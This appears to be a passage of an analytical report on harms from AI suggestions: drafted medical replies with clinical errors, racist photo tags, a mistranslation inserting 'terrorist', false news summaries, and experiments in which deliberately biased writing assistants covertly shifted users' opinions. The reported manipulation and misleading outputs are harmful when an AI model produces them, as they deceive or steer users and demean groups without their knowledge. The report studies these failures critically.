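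Doctors left much of the drafts in place when they edited them. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to the originals than to the unaided replies. GPT-4's drafts included more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies, but were less likely to include instructions to come in or an explanation of what the doctor would do next. Agreement between doctors about the content rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

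Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting GPT-4's assessment instead of using it to express their own. The agreement figure isn't enough to show this, since two people who edit the same text will end up with similar replies even if both check it carefully. The shift away from telling patients to come in is more worrying, because the doctors thought that instruction was worth including when they wrote their own replies, and the main danger in the drafts was misjudged urgency.

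Drafts from real use also contain many errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined drafts from Stanford's hospital system from between October 2024 and January 2025. A physician reviewed 100 of them and found at least one error in 57. The rate for all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers chose half of this sample from drafts that an automated check had flagged. Their definition of an error was also broad and included a lack of empathy, but 54 of the 100 drafts had a problem with clinical reasoning.

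The researchers hoped that software could catch such errors before a clinician saw the draft. They tested two versions of a language-model checker, one of which could also use similar messages that clinicians had already answered. In a larger sample of 1,570 drafts, the two versions flagged 350 and 307, or about a fifth each. The version with past messages agreed with the physician more often, but it flagged only 36 of the 100 reviewed drafts, so it must have missed at least 21 of the 57 that the physician thought faulty.

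In practice, clinicians ignore most AI-drafted replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some from hospitals where the feature was live. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one of these hospital studies and 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% by the follow-up, and clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians used few drafts and almost always edited them before sending.

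The 2.6% is reassuring, but less so than it looks, because the total includes drafts that nobody used. Among the drafts that clinicians did use, the share is between one in fourteen and one in seven, depending on which period the 2.6% comes from. We can't multiply the 2.6% by the Boston study's 7.1% to estimate how many dangerous messages go out, because clinicians presumably leave the better drafts unedited. The Boston doctors also had to work from a draft, while clinicians in a live system can ignore a bad one and start again.

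The drafts also do not reliably save time. In one live trial that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians spent no less time on messages, although they reported less strain. In another, doctors spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer answers.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why clinicians change so much. Using 146,000 conversations from an American hospital's portal, the researchers compared drafts with clinicians' replies and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete. By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by only 25% to 26%.

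The editing score is weak support for the claim by Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one", quoted in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). When the team used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by just 24%, so by the same measure clinicians don't think like one another either. Much of the editing must come from differences in judgment and style, not from errors.

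The finding about questions is stronger evidence of a real gap. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, with no special instructions or training, asked about symptoms in only 2% of replies and about medication in 5%. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. A patient who mentions a headache might get an explanation of headaches when a nurse would have asked when it started. A missing question is probably easier to overlook than a false statement, because everything on the screen may be correct. Further training that rewarded the elements of a good reply partly fixed this, raising the rates to 29% for symptoms and 20% for medication.

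Newer models also write drafts that clinicians prefer. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 real messages without knowing where each reply came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from systems the hospital ran itself, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need less editing. The study didn't measure editing time or patient outcomes, and didn't establish that the drafts were safe.

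Better drafts could even lead to more errors reaching patients if clinicians come to trust the drafts and check them less carefully. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 90% of those. Then 1% of patients get a reply with a serious error. If a better model makes such errors in 4% of drafts, but clinicians catch 60% of them, the share rises to 1.6%.

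## What goes wrong with automatic tags and one-line summaries?

Automatic tags and one-line summaries usually appear without anyone checking them first, whereas a doctor can correct a drafted reply before the patient reads it. The people they describe often aren't there to object. Tags and summaries also read more like statements of fact than other small suggestions do. The tag "ape" on a portrait is a plain claim about the person in it, while a search completion can pass for somebody else's question.

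The person in a photo may never see its tag. A photo site shows the tag to the photographer and to visitors, few of whom will look closely or complain. Suppose a site puts an insulting tag on 50 portraits, 20 people see each one, and one viewer in a thousand reports it. On average, the site will get one complaint. Even if it fixes that portrait within the hour, the other 49 will still have the tag.

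Meanwhile, other features use the tag. The photo-sharing site Flickr tagged pictures to help them come up in searches, according to Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging*, so a stranger looking for apes could have found a portrait of a man. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions that tags also supply picture descriptions for blind people, who can't check them against the picture.

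### Insulting tags on photos and videos

Flickr introduced automatic tags in 2015. Many were correct, such as "architecture", "city" and "skyline" for a photo of London's Tower Bridge. But CNNMoney (2015) reported that Flickr had also tagged a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal", and some photos of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym". Flickr removed some tags from the software's vocabulary and said that the software would improve as users deleted bad tags. This left much of the testing to users, who first had to notice the mistakes.

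Flickr had given the same two tags to a white woman wearing face paint, and CNNMoney took this as a sign that the software wasn't taking skin colour into account. One photo is weak evidence for that, because the software could mistag people in both groups but do so far more often in one. Even if the error rates were equal, the tag would do more harm to a Black man, because racists have long compared Black people to apes.

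Google made a similar mistake soon afterwards. Its new Photos app sorted pictures into albums by subject. In the summer of 2015, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found pictures of himself and a friend in an album labelled "gorillas". In BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, the Google executive Yonatan Zunger calls this one of the bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". Alciné complained on Twitter, and Google resolved the problem within 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*. The error became known quickly because Alciné both used the app and appeared in the pictures.

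One likely cause of such errors is a shortage of training photos of people with dark skin. Katzman and colleagues describe a common concern that tagging systems do worse on groups underrepresented in their training data. A single confidence threshold for every label, like the one in the AWS service, makes the problem worse.

In September 2021, Facebook users who watched a video of Black men got a prompt asking whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The software had presumably tagged the video with a topic and used that tag to write the prompt. Newser's *Video of Black Men Labeled 'Primates' on Facebook* (2021) reports that Darci Groves, a former employee, tweeted the prompt to the company. Facebook apologised to anyone who had seen it and switched off the topic recommendation feature, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*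 (2021). The Daily Mail had uploaded the video more than a year earlier, although the prompt may have been newer.

### What happens when a company removes a label

Google's long-term fix was to stop using the label "gorilla" altogether, even on pictures of gorillas. Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) showed that Google Photos still could not find them. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the newspaper searched a collection of 44 images that included primates, and the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys.

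Suppose a photo service correctly tags 18,000 pictures "gorilla" but also puts the tag on 10 pictures of Black people. The company could require a higher confidence score for the tag, withhold it whenever the software also finds a person in the picture, or stop using it. Each option could prevent some or all of the wrong tags, but could also remove correct ones.

| Repair | Insulting tags left | Correct tags left | Correct tags lost per insult prevented |
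|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18,000 | – |
| Higher threshold for this label | 2 | 9,000 | 1,125 |
| Withhold if there is a person | 3 | 14,000 | 571 |
| Remove the label | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |

Removing the "gorilla" label altogether loses the most correct tags for each insult it prevents. Withholding the label whenever the software detects a person loses the fewest, but this fails when the software doesn't recognise the person as a person. It also removes the tag from family photos taken in front of the gorilla enclosure.

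Only removing the tag brings the number of insults to zero. That matters a great deal if the company thinks even one more would be unacceptable, and showing that another fix had eliminated so rare an error would take a very large test. Losing a correct tag also does little harm, since the user only has to scroll a little longer to find the pictures from the zoo. I expect most people would give up the gorilla tag to prevent the insults.

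Removing a label to prevent harmful mistakes is a bigger loss when more people need the label. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes AlgorithmWatch's 2020 finding that Google's image software had tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun". A company that removed the "gun" tag would also lose it on pictures of real guns, which a moderator might need to find.

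Removing a single label is rarely enough. A picture that scores highly for "gorilla" will probably score highly for "chimpanzee" and "monkey" too, which may be why Google Photos couldn't find those animals. Some systems also add broader categories to each label, and a ban on "gorilla" wouldn't have stopped Facebook's prompt about primates. Removing a label also leaves the model unchanged, so the insult can return if developers use the model for a new feature without the ban. While the ban is in place, outsiders can't easily test whether the model has improved.

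Since the newspaper's test, Google Photos has added a search feature that runs on Gemini, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google was adding a switch to bring back the classic search. The 2023 result may not hold for the newer search, which can interpret requests in ways that a search limited to a fixed list of labels can't.

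### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

When Zunger apologised for the "gorillas" album, he said that Google had also had problems with people of all races being tagged as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). In an accuracy score, a person tagged as a dog, a Black person tagged as a gorilla and a husky tagged as a wolf each count as one error.

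Suppose two systems each tag 10,000 photos. The first makes 100 mistakes, all of them harmless mix-ups between animals. The second makes 60 mistakes, of which 55 are harmless and five are insults to Black people. The second system is more accurate, at 99.4% against 99.0%, but it will hurt people. A developer could count each insult as, say, a thousand mix-ups, but would need a list of the insults in advance. Katzman and colleagues think a complete list is probably impossible, because a tag and a picture that are each harmless can be offensive together.

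Some researchers distinguish four kinds of representational harm, or harm to a social group's standing. Measuring accuracy misses much of this harm, even when every error is known.

| Kind of harm | Example | What an accuracy score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying: treating a group as fixed and visible | Software tags everyone as either a man or a woman | The score can be perfect if the test uses the same two categories |
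| Stereotyping | Photos of men get tags for jobs, photos of women get tags for looks | Every tag may be correct |
| Demeaning | The tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes | The insult counts as one ordinary error |
| Erasing | There are tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah | The test may cover only the tags that the system has |

Katzman and colleagues add that software can harm individuals by assigning them to a group without letting them say who they are. For example, it might tag a non-binary person "man." If the software has no tag for non-binary people, it also erases them as a group.

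Researchers have five main ways to look for these harms. They can search for particular bad tags, compare the tags that different groups get, or compare accuracy between groups. They can also change one detail of a picture, such as adding a cheongsam (a Chinese dress), to see whether the tag "costume" appears. Finally, they can examine the model's internal workings. Katzman and colleagues show that each method can reveal something about all four harms, and conclude that none is definitive.

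Fixing one harm can cause another. Removing every tag for gender or religion stops software from guessing who belongs to which group, but it leaves a photo of suffragists marching with only the tags "people", "walking" and "street". The right choice depends on who will use the tags. Katzman and colleagues suggest that a social media company might remove a risky tag, while a company describing pictures to blind people might keep it and accept some mistakes.

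### "Terrorist" in translated profiles

Removing a word is harder in translation, where almost any word may be needed. In October 2023, users found that Instagram's automatic translation was adding the word "terrorist" to the profiles of some people who described themselves as Palestinian. Readers saw the translation only if they pressed "See translation". The profile owners hadn't asked for a translation and had little reason to press the button themselves, since they already knew what they had written.

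404 Media reported that one user heard about the problem from a friend and tested it on his own Instagram profile. He entered the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and an Arabic phrase meaning "praise be to God". Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." When he left only the Arabic phrase, the translation was "Thank God". The Arabic alone therefore didn't cause the error, but he removed the word and the flag together, so the test doesn't show which of them did.

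Meta, Instagram's owner, apologised and said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations", according to AllSides' *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* (2023). Six days after the discovery, it still hadn't explained the cause. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told 404 Media that the model had probably learned the association from text on the internet. A translation model processes many words together, so "Palestinian" can change how it translates nearby words. This explanation fits the user's test, but Nicholas and Bhatia stressed that outsiders couldn't be certain, partly because Meta didn't disclose which model it used.

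Banning the word "terrorist" would have stopped the insult, but it would also have spoiled translations of news about terrorism. A better check would test whether anything in the original text corresponds to the word, and in this case nothing did.

### False headlines on iPhones

Apple's notification summaries could also add claims that weren't in the original. The feature combines several notifications from one app into one sentence. In December 2024, days after its UK launch, a summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was under arrest for the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare.

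Other errors presented the next stage of a story as if it had already happened. Willison (2024) noted that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister had become "Netanyahu arrested". AppleInsider reported that a summary in January described the darts player Luke Littler as having won the world championship when he had only played his semi-final. A short summary has little room for words like "warrant" and "semi-final", and leaving one out can make the sentence false.

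The news organisations were in much the same position as a person with a wrong tag. The false headlines appeared beside their logos, but each phone generated its own summary, so editors couldn't see what their readers saw and had to rely on them to report mistakes.

The BBC complained in December. Apple didn't reply until January, when it promised an update that would label the summaries as AI-written. Critics thought this inadequate, with some reason, because a label doesn't tell readers which summaries are false. Later that month Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. Apple kept summaries for other apps but put them in italics. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) describes the suspension as temporary.

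Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, said Apple's news summaries shouldn't return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard no language model can meet. Apple brought them back in September 2025 with its iOS 26 software, relying on warnings instead. People who turn the summaries on see a message in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* says users can also report a bad summary. Each news summary is now labelled as the work of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

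The new version may make fewer mistakes. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to find about one wrong summary a week and couldn't recall any since the feature returned. But this is one person's memory, and people notice a false summary only if they read the original or already know the facts. A warning to verify the information also defeats much of the summary's purpose, because someone who opens every article doesn't need a summary.

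### Stereotypes in summaries of messages

The most detailed test of Apple's summaries is *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, which looked for bias as well as false statements. The researchers used Apple's tools for app developers to run the model that writes summaries on the phone. They wrote 200 fictional news stories, made four versions of each with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist, and had the model summarise every version ten times.

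Apple Intelligence's summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53% of cases for White people, 64% for Black people, 86% for Hispanic people and 89% for Asian people, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The stories stated the ethnicity, so these mentions weren't errors and an accuracy score would miss the pattern. But people who read many such summaries would see Asian people's ethnicity mentioned far more often than White people's, as though being White were normal and needed no comment.

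The researchers also wrote more than 70,000 texts that mentioned two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A good summary would leave this ambiguous, but 77% of the summaries picked one of the two. Of those choices, 67% followed gender stereotypes, such as making the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he", compared with about half if the choices were random. The main problem is therefore that the model chooses at all, though its choices are also biased.

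In another 900 texts, on subjects such as disability, religion and sexual orientation, the model invented a connection 15% of the time. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive, without specifying which, and the summary attributed the result to the client who was gay. In another text, one of two panellists didn't know the topic, and the summary identified that panellist as the one with short stature.

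A smaller model from Google, Gemma3-1B, invented connections in 6% of the same scenarios, and 59% of those connections matched stereotypes, compared with 72% for Apple's model. Multiplying the two rates for each model shows that Google's invented a stereotyped connection in about 3.5% of scenarios and Apple's in 10.8%. This is good evidence that a small model doesn't have to make this mistake as often as Apple's did.

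The AI Forensics study is much weaker evidence of how often iPhone users see such summaries. AI Forensics acknowledges that it wrote the texts to expose bias and that real messages may differ. AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw, since people may seldom write that way. That objection is fair for the figures on jobs and invented connections, but it doesn't apply to the test on ethnicity, where nothing in the stories was ambiguous.

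Suspending news summaries did not fix these problems, because summaries of personal and work messages kept running. A large news organisation can also complain about a false headline, but the gay client in the example would probably never learn that a summary on somebody else's phone had wrongly described him as testing positive.

Apple still offers the feature. Its guide for visionOS 27, the software for its Vision Pro headset, includes instructions for turning summaries on or off for each app. In 2026, Apple announced a third generation of its models, developed with Google, including a new on-device model with about 3 billion parameters. AI Forensics tested an earlier model, so its figures may not apply to current summaries.

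Google was more cautious on its Pixel phones, where summaries cover only chats. Android Authority says this limit is meant to avoid Apple's failures with news. The phone also skips short notifications and messages that mix languages or contain only emoji. Chats are still hard to summarize, because a few lines full of slang, sarcasm or private jokes give a model little context. They are also where a false summary is most likely to be about a private person. Gemma3-1B's better results don't show that Pixel summaries are free of stereotypes, because Pixel phones use a different model.

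After two months with the feature, an Android Authority reviewer found the summaries excellent and far better than Apple's, but rare. He received hundreds of notifications a day and could still go several days without seeing a summary.

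## Do suggestions change what people write, search for and believe?

A false headline or a wrong tag misleads people directly. Suggestions could also do harm more gradually, by influencing what people write, look up or think while they are busy with something else. Experiments give good evidence that suggestions change what people write. Suggestions also shift opinions a little, at least for a few minutes. The evidence that search completions could swing elections is much weaker.

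### Opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey, which they could accept word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions steered its suggestions in favour of social media for one group and against it for another.

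People who wrote their posts unaided argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences, and people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to do so. The doubling comes from a logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the share probably rose to about 44%, not 56%. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

Some participants may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant moved the average post by 0.29 on a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of the shift.

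In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Researchers often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. *d* was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A *d* of 0.22 means that a randomly chosen person from the favourable group would have a more favourable view than a randomly chosen person from the unaided group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

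Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so they couldn't see who had changed their mind. A follow-up study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, partly fixed this. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and some read a list of the model's arguments before they started.

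People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. That could mean half of them moved one point, or one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. This may be because writing with suggestions is especially persuasive, but a list is also easier to skim than text that appears in the middle of your own sentence.

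For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions supported, while those who wrote unaided didn't change their opinions. This is the best evidence that suggestions can shift opinions, because the researchers followed the same people over time and covered four new topics. But many of the researchers were also on the 2023 team, so a replication by a separate group would still be valuable.

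About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. If so, just reading a suggestion can change someone's opinion. Without such an effect, we would expect this group to be further from the model's view than average, because Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with the assistant accept fewer suggestions. Williams-Ceci was less definite, telling Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could refer to the average for all participants.

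It's not clear why the suggestions change people's opinions. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or work out what they think from what they wrote. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Gradual persuasion by good arguments seems less likely, since posts in the 2023 experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that suggestions appear just as people are deciding what to say next and anchor their thinking to a particular framing, although its evidence is not strictly causal.

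### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

Most people don't report bias in the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received them in the *Science Advances* study called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant contradicted their opinion, compared with 10% when it agreed with them.

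These figures probably exaggerate how little people notice. The question combined "reasonable" and "balanced", and someone can find a suggestion reasonable without thinking it balanced. Most participants also said the assistant hadn't influenced them, and many of them may have been right, because the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by only ten percentage points.

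In the second *Science Advances* experiment, telling people that the suggestions were biased did not reduce the shift, whether they were told before the task or afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

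The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since it divided 1,097 people among several groups, but a warning that removed most of the shift would probably have shown up. This suggests that the general disclaimers some companies rely on don't prevent most of the shift. Apple's red warning about news summaries is somewhat different because it tells people to check facts, which they can do by opening the article. People have no similar way to check whether suggestions have changed their opinion of fracking.

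Williams-Ceci and her colleagues wonder whether a warning would work better beside each biased suggestion. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI for help.

### Writing style

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested a bias that nobody had designed, unlike the deliberate bias in the opinion experiments. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

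The researchers' instructions to the model didn't mention a country, but the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

Participants accepted only 12% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, and about two-thirds of the rejected ones were on the screen for less than half a second before the writer typed past them. Yet the model wrote about 53% of the characters in the average Indian participant's text and 42% in the average American's. Suggestions can therefore have a large influence even when writers reject most of them, because the software offers a new one at almost every pause and each one accepted can add several words.

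The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indians who used suggestions moved further towards the Americans' unaided style (*d* = 0.22) than Americans who used them moved towards the Indians' (*d* = 0.12).

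The details also became less specific. One unaided essay about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while essays written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many festivals. One participant described making biryani "in Malabar style", with nutmeg, while another's assisted essay described the dish as having "rich flavors and spices".

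The leave request is a better test of style because it has little to do with food or festivals. Without suggestions, a simple classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written the email 83% of the time. With suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people who saw suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what Indian participants chose to write about.

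| Topic of the essay | Without suggestions (24 people) | With suggestions (36 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi as favourite food | 0 | 3 (8%) |
| Christmas as favourite festival | 3 (13%) | 5 (14%) |
| An Indian as favourite public figure | 13 (54%) | 16 (44%) |

If three of the 60 people liked sushi best and suggestions made no difference, chance alone would put all three in the group with suggestions about one time in five. The difference for Christmas is tiny. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about these choices.

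Some of the researchers' other statistics also look more certain than they are. The similarity test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, but the texts came from only 118 people, and each one appears in dozens of pairs. The researchers also conclude that Indians had to modify suggestions more often than Americans did, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%. With 144 and 116 tasks, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. Their test compared repeated random samples of the same tasks, which can make even a small gap look significant.

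The main result is still plausible, partly because texts almost automatically become more alike if one model writes about half of each. The doctors who edited GPT-4's drafts also ended up with replies that resembled one another. But the experiment with Indians and Americans doesn't show that anyone's own style changed, because nobody wrote anything without suggestions afterwards. Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, so people have a good reason to keep accepting phrases they wouldn't have chosen.

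### How people judge each other

Suggested replies can also affect what two people think of each other. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of crowd workers discuss a policy issue by text message for about seven minutes. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use Google's suggested replies. Suggested replies made up 14% of all messages, and access to them raised the number of messages sent per minute by 10%.

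Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used suggested replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative they rated their partner and the less close they felt. Their guesses were only weakly correlated with actual use (0.22, where 1 is a perfect match), so some people probably got the blame for replies they had typed themselves. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who finds a partner cold may be quicker to suspect them of using suggested replies.

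Actually using suggested replies had the opposite effect. People rated partners who used more of them as more cooperative and felt closer to those partners. Because people who click many replies may differ in other ways, such as being friendlier, the researchers used the random assignment to estimate the effect. They compared people whose partners had suggested replies available with people whose partners didn't, then scaled up the difference in ratings according to how much availability had increased use. This method is sound if having replies available affects the other person only through the replies sent.

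In a second experiment, 291 pairs had either Google's suggested replies, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions (*d* = 0.35) or Google's (*d* = 0.32). These differences nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, so seeing negative suggestions had little effect on the messages people wrote themselves. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none.

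*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues that had a similar null result. The study found that suggested replies were more positive than what people write themselves, but they didn't make the messages users composed more positive. The 2024 paper also reports a null result of its own, as its title indicates.

The findings on tone seem to conflict with the opinion experiments, where people's views may have shifted even if they accepted none of the suggestions. The most likely explanation is that a 24-word suggestion about the death penalty contains an argument to remember, while a reply such as "Sounds good!" does not.

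*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people trust a message less if they believe AI was involved, especially in emotionally meaningful situations, because they think the sender made less effort. Much of that evidence comes from asking people to imagine a situation. Still, it seems reasonable to expect that a suggested reply to news of a death would reduce trust in the sender more than a suggested "See you at six".

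### Search completions and elections

Robert Epstein, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit research institute in California, argues that a search engine could shift votes by hiding negative completions for one candidate and showing them for the other. He calls this the "search suggestion effect". *Study Suggests Big Tech Can Influence Flocks of Undecided Voters* (Pope, 2024) describes five randomised experiments from his team's 2024 paper. People clicked negative completions much more often than neutral or positive ones. In a simulated election, hiding the negative ones for one candidate could turn an even split among undecided voters into one of more than 90 to 10.

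Epstein's team explains that a negative completion matters because it leads to search results that may be strongly biased against the candidate. The 90 to 10 figure therefore includes the effect of reading those results as well as the effect of the completion. To test the completion alone, researchers would show some people a negative completion and others a neutral one, then give everyone the same results.

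The number of completions shown also matters. Epstein (2017) found in *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online* that people are more likely to click a completion when the list is longer, but that a single negative completion has less effect in a longer list. Four completions gave the best combination of these two effects for someone who wanted to steer searches.

Critics mostly object to generalizing from these experiments to real elections. Their published criticism is of Epstein's earlier work on the order of search results, but much of it applies equally to completions. In the earlier experiments, as Reason points out, people used an imitation search engine for up to 15 minutes to read about a foreign election they knew nothing about. Voters in a real election have usually heard of the candidates and have other sources of information. Participants in the 2024 experiments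 were also undecided and mostly unfamiliar with the candidates.

Epstein's estimates of real votes depend heavily on the laboratory figures. The Daily Signal reports that one set of estimates came from a sample of 95 voters and a formula based on his 2015 experiments. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that the abstract of the 2015 paper gives a shift of "20% or more" among undecided voters, while Epstein has spoken elsewhere of up to 80% in some demographic groups. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had found flaws in Epstein's method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). Google has an interest in the answer, but the laboratory conditions are still not very realistic.

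The size of the effect in a real election depends heavily on the missing information. If the laboratory result applied directly, a search engine could move 40,000 of 100,000 undecided voters to one candidate. Now suppose that only 20% ever see the biased completions, and that they shift by 4 percentage points instead of 40 because they know more about the candidates and find a mixture of results. The search engine would then move 800 voters, one-fiftieth as many. Both the 20% and the 4 points are guesses, and we can't tell from a simulated election whether 40,000 or 800 is closer to the real number.

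Epstein accepts that his figure is "likely the upper limit", but argues that repeated exposure makes up for this. Epstein, Newland and Tang tested repeated exposure in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, using simulations of Google search, Twitter and the voice assistant Alexa on 1,488 undecided American voters. According to the paper's title, repetition can cause increasingly large shifts. But none of the simulations was designed around search completions, and real voters also see opposing messages between searches.

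His team also estimated that biased completions and search results together could have given Hillary Clinton 1.5 to 2 million extra votes in 2016. The estimate holds only if all the assumptions about voters are correct and Google favoured her, which the company denies.

The best evidence that completions affect everyday searches is Stephens-Davidowitz's comparison of searches before and after Google removed an antisemitic completion, but the comparison had no control group and didn't measure people's beliefs.

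People can also read too much into the research on writing assistants. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change an election, but his team measured opinions on issues, not votes. Many people who change their mind about fracking will still vote for the same party.

### From an experiment to everyday use

We don't know how long the changes in opinion last. The researchers measured them soon after the writing task, and nobody has reported surveying the same people again a month later. The effect could fade overnight, or it could build up in someone who sees similar suggestions every day. People might also get better at ignoring the suggestions.

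The writing tasks were also unusual because participants had to write about a political or social issue, while most emails are about everyday matters such as meetings and deliveries. The results apply best to people who use text completion for essays, social media posts or letters to a newspaper.

The length of a suggestion probably matters too. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studies single-word suggestions, cites earlier evidence that longer ones may influence the opinions people express more. Gmail's newer one-click drafts have much more room for an argument than a search completion of four or five words, so the opinion experiments may be more relevant to these drafts than to the short replies they replaced.

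Even a one-word answer can influence people if they pay attention to it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. The researchers then showed them an AI's answer and asked whether they wanted to change theirs. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs 33% of the time. An automatic tag in the corner of a photo gets much less attention than an answer shown this directly, so its influence could be much weaker.

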